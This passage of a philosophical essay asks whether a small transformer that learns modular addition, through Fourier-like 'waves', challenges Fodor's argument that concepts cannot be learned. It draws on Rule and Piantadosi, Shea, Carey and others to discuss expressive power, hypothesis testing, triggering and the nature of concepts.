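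In 2012, the cognitive scientist Amy Perfors proposed a distinction that clarifies the disagreement. A learner's latent hypotheses are all those it could in principle represent, while its explicit hypotheses are those it actually represents. Learning can't add to the latent hypotheses, but it can make some of them explicit. For the transformer of Nanda and colleagues, the latent hypotheses include every possible setting of its more than 200,000 weights, and the network has only one of these settings at any moment.

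An experiment that Sourabh Niyogi described at the 2005 symposium shows how the distinction applies to people. Participants moved blocks on a screen, watched some of them light up others, and heard descriptions with the invented verbs "gorp", "pilk" and "seb". Some participants never noticed the different kinds of blocks. They took all three verbs to mean "cause to light up" and could only guess which verb fitted a new event. Others discovered four kinds of blocks and three causal laws, and could tell the verbs apart. Niyogi observed that we can count either the concepts available under a person's current theory or those available under any theory the person could reach. By the second count, even the participants who never noticed the different kinds of blocks had all three concepts.

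Nativists choose the second count. According to Rule and Piantadosi, the philosopher Georges Rey distinguishes the expressive power a thinker can actually use from semantic expressive power, which covers everything the thinker's primitives could ever express. Learning can increase only the first. Carey replied that possessing a concept then becomes "unproblematic, but empty", because even the most extreme anti-nativist agrees that every concept people end up with was a possible outcome of their development.

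Rule and Piantadosi object to arguments from expressive power by arguing that the human mind can in principle carry out any computation, as a general-purpose computer can. If so, its expressive power is already at the maximum, and learning a concept must be something other than increasing that power. This argument doesn't apply to the modular addition network, which accepts exactly two numbers and so can't add three.

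Their argument about limited resources may transfer better. Suppose a mind can combine at most five symbols at a time and so can't form a thought that requires six. If it names each group of three symbols, it can form the thought by combining the two names. A learned wave might help a network in a similar way. Planting waves did help networks generalize in the experiment by Hampton and colleagues. But this shows only that the waves make a solution easier to reach, since networks without them could express the same functions.

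Rule and Piantadosi also propose treating possession as a matter of degree:

degree of possession of c = T(c) − R(c).

T(c) is the total information needed to specify the concept c, and R(c) is the part that the learner must extract from its environment. For example, three word processors can all display any text, but they require different amounts of information from the user to produce *The Hobbit*. With only a keyboard, the user has to supply about 587,000 bits. If the program has an unlabeled button for each of the 19 chapters, the user only has to supply their order, which takes about 57 bits. If a single button produces the whole book, one click is enough. The three programs have the same expressive power, but they already contain very different amounts of the book.

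We can calculate part of R(c) for modular addition. The 113 input symbols are interchangeable before training, and relabeling them produces 113!/112 different addition tables, or about 2 × 10¹⁸². Picking out the right table takes about 606 bits. The random starting weights contain no information about which table is right, so all 606 must come from the training pairs. Each answer provides at most log₂ 113 ≈ 6.8 bits, so a network of this kind needs at least 89 pairs to identify the table. The transformer trained by Nanda and colleagues needed thousands of pairs.

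With respect to the labels, the untrained network is like the word processor with only a keyboard, and Gromov's network is like the one with a single button. A nativist can fairly answer that Fodor asked what a system can express, not how much data it needs to get there, and the network gives no evidence against Fodor on expressive power. But in that sense, the untrained network already possesses every table its weights could produce, including addition with scrambled labels, so possessing a table doesn't explain why the network ends up with that one rather than another.

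### Does gradient descent test hypotheses?

A nativist can describe training in Fodor's terms. Each setting of the weights is a hypothesis about the addition table, the loss measures how badly the hypothesis fits the evidence, and each training step replaces it with a slightly better one. Rule and Piantadosi describe deep neural networks in much this way when they explain the scope of Fodor's argument.

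However, premise 2 is plausible only if the learner represents the hypothesis before accepting it. The participant in the flurg experiment needs the concept GREEN because she has to consider the possibility that "flurg" means green. During training, the network only produces scores, and a separate procedure computes how each weight affected the error. The network doesn't consider the possibility that the answers come from adding angles, and the procedure doesn't represent that possibility either, because it treats the weights purely as numbers. We can interpret a setting of the weights as a hypothesis, but the network can't represent that hypothesis without already having those weights.

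Shea thinks Fodor's argument rests on a deeper mistake than its focus on hypothesis testing. Fodor assumed that a psychological process can produce a new representation only through steps that make sense given what the existing representations mean, as the steps of an inference do. Shea calls this the assumption of explanation-by-content. If it were true, any representation that didn't arise in this way would be innate or the result of something like a blow to the head.

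According to Shea, neural networks provide counterexamples. Before training, the activity of a hidden unit already correlates with many features of the input. These correlations aren't enough to make the unit represent anything, but a learning procedure can use them to build patterns of activity that do. We explain how these patterns develop by referring to individual units and their correlations, and we explain what the finished network does by referring to the patterns and what they represent.

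Fodor argued that distributed representations, which are spread over many units, offer nothing new. In his view, the units are either neurons, in which case the distribution concerns only how the brain implements thought, or simpler representations, in which case the distributed representation is just a complex concept. Shea replies that units that aren't representations can still belong in a psychological explanation, because they explain how the distributed representation developed.

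Modular addition fits Shea's account well. He and colleagues derived equations for a simplified network that explain how a wave grows from its height and phase alignment, without referring to what the wave stands for. To explain how the trained network adds, however, we have to mention that its waves encode the positions of numbers on a circle. Meaning does enter training at one point, because the experimenters decide that each output stands for a number and supply the right answers. Shea allows for this, as long as existing representations only help to cause the new one.

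*On the impossibility of acquiring more powerful structures* (1986) already used a simple neural network to answer Fodor. It argued that richer structures can emerge through self-organization, without combining existing elements in the way Fodor had in mind.

Another way out is to accept that learning is hypothesis testing but deny that this makes it circular. Deigan (2021), in *Don't Trust Fodor's Guide in Monte Carlo*, considers learners that generate hypotheses at random. Such a learner might take a very long time to generate a particular hypothesis again, so it can't reliably consider that hypothesis until it has found and stored it. If having a concept requires being able to use it reliably, the learner acquires the concept in the course of testing. The network is a little like these learners because its starting weights are random. But as Rule and Piantadosi point out, Deigan's argument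 covers only learners for which randomness is essential. Given its starting weights and a fixed set of training pairs, gradient descent follows a fixed path, and kernel machines have grokked modular addition without random starting weights.

The nativist's best answer is to agree that gradient descent doesn't test hypotheses and conclude that it isn't learning. Shea notes that Fodor eventually accepted that people can acquire concepts without testing hypotheses, but explained how this happens by innate constraints. On that view, training would merely trigger the waves.

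### Learning or triggering?

An experience triggers a concept if it causes the learner to acquire the concept without giving the learner any reason for it. Fodor's examples of acquisition without learning included imprinting, in which a young bird sees an object early in life and comes to treat it as its parent. We can distinguish learning from triggering by asking whether the result depends on the structure of the experience.

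Shea illustrates this with an account of how infants learn to recognize faces. Newborns prefer to look at patterns that resemble a face, apparently without having learned to. Because of this preference, another system receives many faces as input and gradually extracts the features that distinguish one person, say John, from everyone else. If seeing John merely triggered an innate ability to recognize him, it would be an accident that the infant needs to see John and not someone else. The learning account explains why the infant needs to see John, since that is how it gets the information about his face.

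By this test, the modular addition network learns its waves. A trigger would produce the same representation whatever the table contained, but this network's representation depends on the table. Sivasankar's results show that when the task is multiplication, the network organizes its activity by the exponents instead of the usual order of the numbers. When the answers are random, as in an experiment by Varma and colleagues, the network can only memorize them.

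The network also differs from an animal with a specialized learning mechanism. The indigo bunting, a migratory songbird, needs to see the night sky when young to learn to navigate. If it grows up under an artificial sky with the wrong stars, it can be permanently disoriented. Rule and Piantadosi argue that the bird already has most of the representation and needs only a few observations to locate the north star. The transformer has no comparable mechanism dedicated to addition, and similar transformers have learned to combine permutations.

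In *LOT 2*, Fodor sketched an account of concept acquisition that somewhat resembles grokking. People first learn a stereotype, such as what a typical doorknob looks like. If the stereotype is close enough to an attractor, a state the brain tends to move toward from nearby states, the brain automatically settles there and produces the concept DOORKNOB. Fodor accepted that the first stage is learning, but he denied that a stereotype is a concept. The second stage produces a concept, but he considered it a brute neurological process and therefore not learning.

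Grokking also begins with memorization and ends with the network settling into a particular kind of solution. But gradient descent on the same training pairs produces both the memorization and the later change, so no separate process takes over from learning. The data also affect where the attractors are, since the neurons in Tian's simplified network can settle into states other than waves if there are too few training pairs. Fodor took the initial arrangement of the attractors to be innate, although Rule and Piantadosi note that he left open whether learning could change it later. If the evidence helps determine where the attractors are, settling into one can be a response to that evidence.

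The nativist's best answer is that the network only selects from a fixed range of possibilities. Fodor wrote that a theory of conceptual change must explain "how the environment selects among the innately specified concepts" (quoted in *Nativism, rationalism and empiricism*, 2014). In the published record of the Royaumont debate, the editor's commentary on Papert's talk similarly describes learning, in Chomsky's and Fodor's view, as activating the right device at the right time. Incoming information, in this view, only tests filters that are already built in.

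Biology provided a model for this view. The body produces a huge variety of antibodies before it encounters a foreign molecule, and the molecule then causes the cells that make a matching one to multiply. Immunologists had earlier thought that the molecule instructs the body how to shape the antibody. In 1967, the immunologist Niels Jerne suggested that learning might also work by selection rather than instruction. Massimo Piattelli-Palmarini argued in 1989 that biology had repeatedly replaced theories of instruction with theories of selection, and that the study of language should do the same. *Ever since language and learning*, which looks back at the Royaumont debate, concludes that later findings support Fodor's argument.

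But selection isn't the same as triggering. An antibody multiplies because it fits the foreign molecule, so the outcome depends on the molecule's structure. A process can therefore select from existing possibilities and still respond to evidence as Fodor required of learning. The comparison with triggering is more convincing when the possibilities are few and nearly ready for use, as they seem to be in the indigo bunting. It is less convincing for the network, whose possibilities include about 10¹⁸² versions of the addition table alone.

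However, the frequency of the waves is arbitrary. The training pairs support using waves over the usual order of the numbers, but even the full table does not favor frequency 14 over frequency 15. Small differences in the starting weights can settle which one the network uses. By Fodor's standard, the network could have learned to encode positions on a circle, but not which circle to use.

### Can so small a network have concepts?

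Fodor could grant all of this and reply that waves are not concepts. Concepts, as he understood them, can combine to form an unlimited range of thoughts. At the 2005 symposium, the psychologist James McClelland suggested that learning could start from individual objects and group them into clusters, which would serve as concepts. Fodor answered that statistical clusters don't combine in the right way. Laurence and Margolis give a standard example. A typical pet is a dog or a cat, and a typical fish looks something like a trout, but a typical pet fish is a goldfish, which resembles neither.

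The network's waves do better than clusters on this point. The network can combine the angles for any two numbers, including pairs absent from its training data, and the result depends on the two angles in a regular way. But a wave is far less versatile than BROWN or COW, because this is the only combination the network can make. It produces its answer as a list of scores and can't use that answer as an input to another sum. It also can't deny that 3 + 6 is 2, wonder whether it is, or combine a number with any other kind of concept.

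Fodor also objected to identifying concepts with skills. Many psychologists treat the ability to sort things correctly as proof that someone has a concept. He thought this was backward, because people sort things by thinking about what they are, and can think about many things they can't sort. The network's task is to sort pairs of numbers into 113 groups, and its accuracy on unseen pairs measures how well it does so. For Fodor, high accuracy alone would not show that the network has any concepts.

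A small network can still be relevant to Fodor's argument. Shea points out that some mental states can be accurate or inaccurate without having concepts as parts. For example, an animal might have a single state that means "there is a snake on the ground", with no part that stands for snakes. Shea argues that Fodor's reasons for nativism apply equally to such states. If learning can produce a new primitive representation of this kind without hypothesis testing, then such representations need not be innate. A nativist could limit the argument to concepts, but would then have to explain why concepts can't develop in a similar way. The network can't show whether human concepts do, because it has no thoughts that a new concept could be part of.

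Millière and Buckner instead use the case against the view that language models are like giant lookup tables of memorized inputs and outputs. The early phase of training fits that view, but the later phases show that transformers can learn general, rule-like algorithms, even for a task as rigid as arithmetic. This conclusion is about computation and doesn't depend on whether the network has concepts. They also caution that such studies mostly use toy models, which may differ from large language models in architecture, training data and size.

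The trained network still contains a lookup table. Millière and Buckner note that the embedding essentially memorizes how far to rotate for each input number. But this table has only 113 entries, one for each number, and the network uses them to calculate the answers for all 12,769 pairs.
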